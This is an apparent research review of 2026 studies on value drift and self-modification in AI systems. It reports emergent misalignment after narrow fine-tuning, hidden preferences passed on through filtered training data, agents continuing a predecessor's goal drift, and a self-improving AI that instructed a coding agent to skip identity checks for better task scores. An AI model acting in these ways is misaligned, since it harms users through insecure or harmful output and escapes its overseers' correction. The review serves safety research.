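In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models more freedom by letting six of them rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started from an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov asked the models to make themselves better in some runs and happier in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54. Most runs had a limit of 20 revisions, but Stroganov let one continue to 101.

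The prompts of all six models included honesty, clarity and curiosity, and still did after a hundred revisions. The wording was much less stable. When GPT-4o revised its prompt to improve itself, about 30 per cent of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new. It output the phrase "remarkable evolution" for one revision that had mainly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". Two Claude models output a statement that they were finished in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o did so in one of its nine. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72 per cent of its drafts, compared with less than 4 per cent for GPT-4o.

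These runs come close to testing the old question, because a model with no assigned goal could write anything into its own instructions. But its weights stayed the same throughout. If training has given those weights a tendency to write about honesty, the tendency is as strong at revision 100 as at revision 1, without anything having to preserve it. A test of a self-modifying AI would check whether honesty survived changes to the weights. As Stroganov points out, the study also measured what the prompts said, and a model can write "be honest" without being honest.

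Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied how value statements affect a coding agent's work. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour. Before each session it read a short statement of values. The four statements came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read irrelevant text of about the same length. Liang and colleagues tested all of these on six tasks, with ten runs each.

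On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every agent with the openness statement beat every agent with the conservation statement. The openness agents had all switched to new search methods, while the conservation agents had all kept the column-based one. Across all six tasks, the openness agents did better in about 79 per cent of pairings. The statements made more difference when the agent had more freedom to change its program. In the sliding-tile game 2048, the average scores for different statements were 1.81 standard deviations apart when the agent could rewrite the whole program, and 0.70 apart when part of it was fixed.

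In all of these runs, the experimenters restored the original statement before every session, so it could not drift. In separate runs on the polygon problem, they let agents edit it. The score differences between the statements then shrank to about a third of their earlier size, as the openness agents did worse and the conservation agents did better. Most of the statements became advice about the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

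This looks a little like a means replacing an end, since a text about how to work in general became a set of notes on one problem. But the agent had no evident attachment to the statement. The experimenters gave it the statement as an instruction, and it rewrote the text while trying to get a better score. Liang and colleagues measured scores and computer code, so we can't tell whether the agent held any of the values.

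### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning provides much stronger evidence that a model's conduct can change for the worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals, which lead a model to help users who ask for something harmful. An emergently misaligned model may behave badly without being asked to. Emergent misalignment occurs in models of many kinds and sizes, even when fine-tuning makes only a tiny adjustment to the weights.

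*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why so little training can have such a large effect. After narrow fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Blocking a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity during a repeat of the fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while blocking an equally large random set left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the first set of patterns to a model without this fine-tuning made it misaligned too.

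So the model contained something like a bad character before the narrow training, and the training brought it out. Yudkowsky's argument that hostile motives are too complex to arise by chance is weak here, because the model has already learned from human text how hostile people behave. The change needed may be small, like the flipped bit that turns seeking something into avoiding it.

It is less clear how deep the change goes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the lengths were evened out, training could still make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A change that depends on such superficial features doesn't look much like the adoption of new values.

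Some questions bring out the misalignment much more than others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning. This fits both the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing tendencies and Pope's view that a model's values depend on the situation.

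All of these studies judged models by their answers, and some also examined internal activity. A pattern of activity that causes bad answers is better evidence of how a model works internally than the answers alone, but it doesn't establish that the model has a final goal and makes plans to achieve it.

Values that developers did not choose can also survive training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as achievement and power, while those built on Gemma preferred words about communion, or closeness to others. The paper traces both preferences to the underlying models. These word scores are evidence of a bias in judgment, which reward models could pass on to the models they help train.

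### A preference passed down ten generations

One model's output often becomes another's training data, which makes the second model a successor in a loose sense. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a preference would survive a long chain of such successors. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They threw away any output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. That copy produced the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations in each of three chains.

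When asked to choose an animal, the model that had learned directly about owls mentioned them every time. Its first successor, trained only on numbers, mentioned them in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The simple compounding formula assumes the same risk at every step, so if each step had kept only 55.6 per cent, it would have predicted about 0.3 per cent for the tenth generation, which is far too low. After the first step, each generation kept about 90 per cent of the previous rate on average.

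When Vo and colleagues then removed the standard system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. But on every question, its internal activity was still shifted in the direction typical of the owl-loving models. When they added this shift to the original model's activity, that model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. Nearly every study of drift tests only the answers, which in this case would have led to the wrong conclusion that the preference was gone.

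The chains are not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of their output passed the filter, while almost all the output from two other models failed. Each generation also began from a fresh copy of the original model, which had no special preference for owls, so the preference had little chance to grow. Vo and colleagues describe a similar study by Roe and colleagues, who followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning. In most runs the traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

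An interest in owls is harmless, but the result suggests that an unwanted preference could also survive in a successor model, even if developers had filtered out every word about it. It also suggests that a preference developers want to keep could fade if it was added recently and each new model started from a version without it.

### Long tasks, memories and tools

An agent can also drift within a single task, but the coding agents in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) showed no sign of gradually losing track of the goal. They spent hours building browser games and called the underlying model about a thousand times, and software several times replaced the record of their work with a shorter summary. Over whole runs, between 96 and 100 per cent of their operations served the task, and on the largest tasks at least 94 per cent did. The share dipped on the largest tasks for one model, Kimi K3, but the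 dip came early in the run.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents under pressure to depart from their goal. The agents ran a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models mostly kept to this goal. But when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. An AI that reads its predecessor's notes could therefore inherit a goal it would not have adopted by itself.

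AI agents sometimes fail on very long runs for no obvious reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. A run can involve more than 20 million tokens, or fragments of text. Capable models made a profit most of the time, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown", a loop from which it rarely recovered. Meltdowns were no more common when the model's working memory was full. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that summarising the record of a run can silently erase a constraint. An agent that then breaks the constraint does so because it no longer has the constraint in front of it, not because it has rejected it.

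Agents that change themselves between tasks can also become less safe. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), models that train on their own output refuse fewer harmful requests, and agents that store their experiences can pick up unsafe habits that override their original constraints.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially clear case from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno. An AI could rewrite both a coding agent and the procedure it used to improve that agent. When the experimenters added tasks involving websites that could not prove their identity in the normal way, the AI gave the coding agent a permanent instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without such websites.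 The AI needed no bad motive for this, because skipping the check helped with the added tasks and the improvement procedure kept changes that helped.

All of these studies measured behaviour. Most research on self-improvement also gives us little idea how often a result would recur. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22 per cent independently checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Reruns matter for any claim about drift, because an agent that usually behaves well but occasionally fails badly will look stable in most single runs.

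### What caused the changes

Hardly any of these results shows a model's values changing by themselves. The meltdowns in Vending-Bench come closest, since the agents' behavior broke down while their weights and instructions stayed the same. But the agents seem to have lost track of the task, and there is no sign that they acquired a new aim. In Stroganov's runs without an assigned goal, which left ample room for a new aim, the stated values hardly changed.

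Training caused the largest changes. Fine-tuning on narrow examples produced emergent misalignment, and the preference for owls spread and faded because people trained one model on another's output. The developers did not ask for the broader effects, so these effects could look spontaneous to someone who saw only the finished model.

Instructions and other text explain why Liang and colleagues' coding agents differed and why trading agents continued a weaker agent's drift. Sahoo and colleagues' model changed its answers because new prompts asked it to. Selection for success on the tasks caused the skipped identity check. It may also explain why agents turned their value statements into advice about polygons, although Liang and colleagues did not test this separately.
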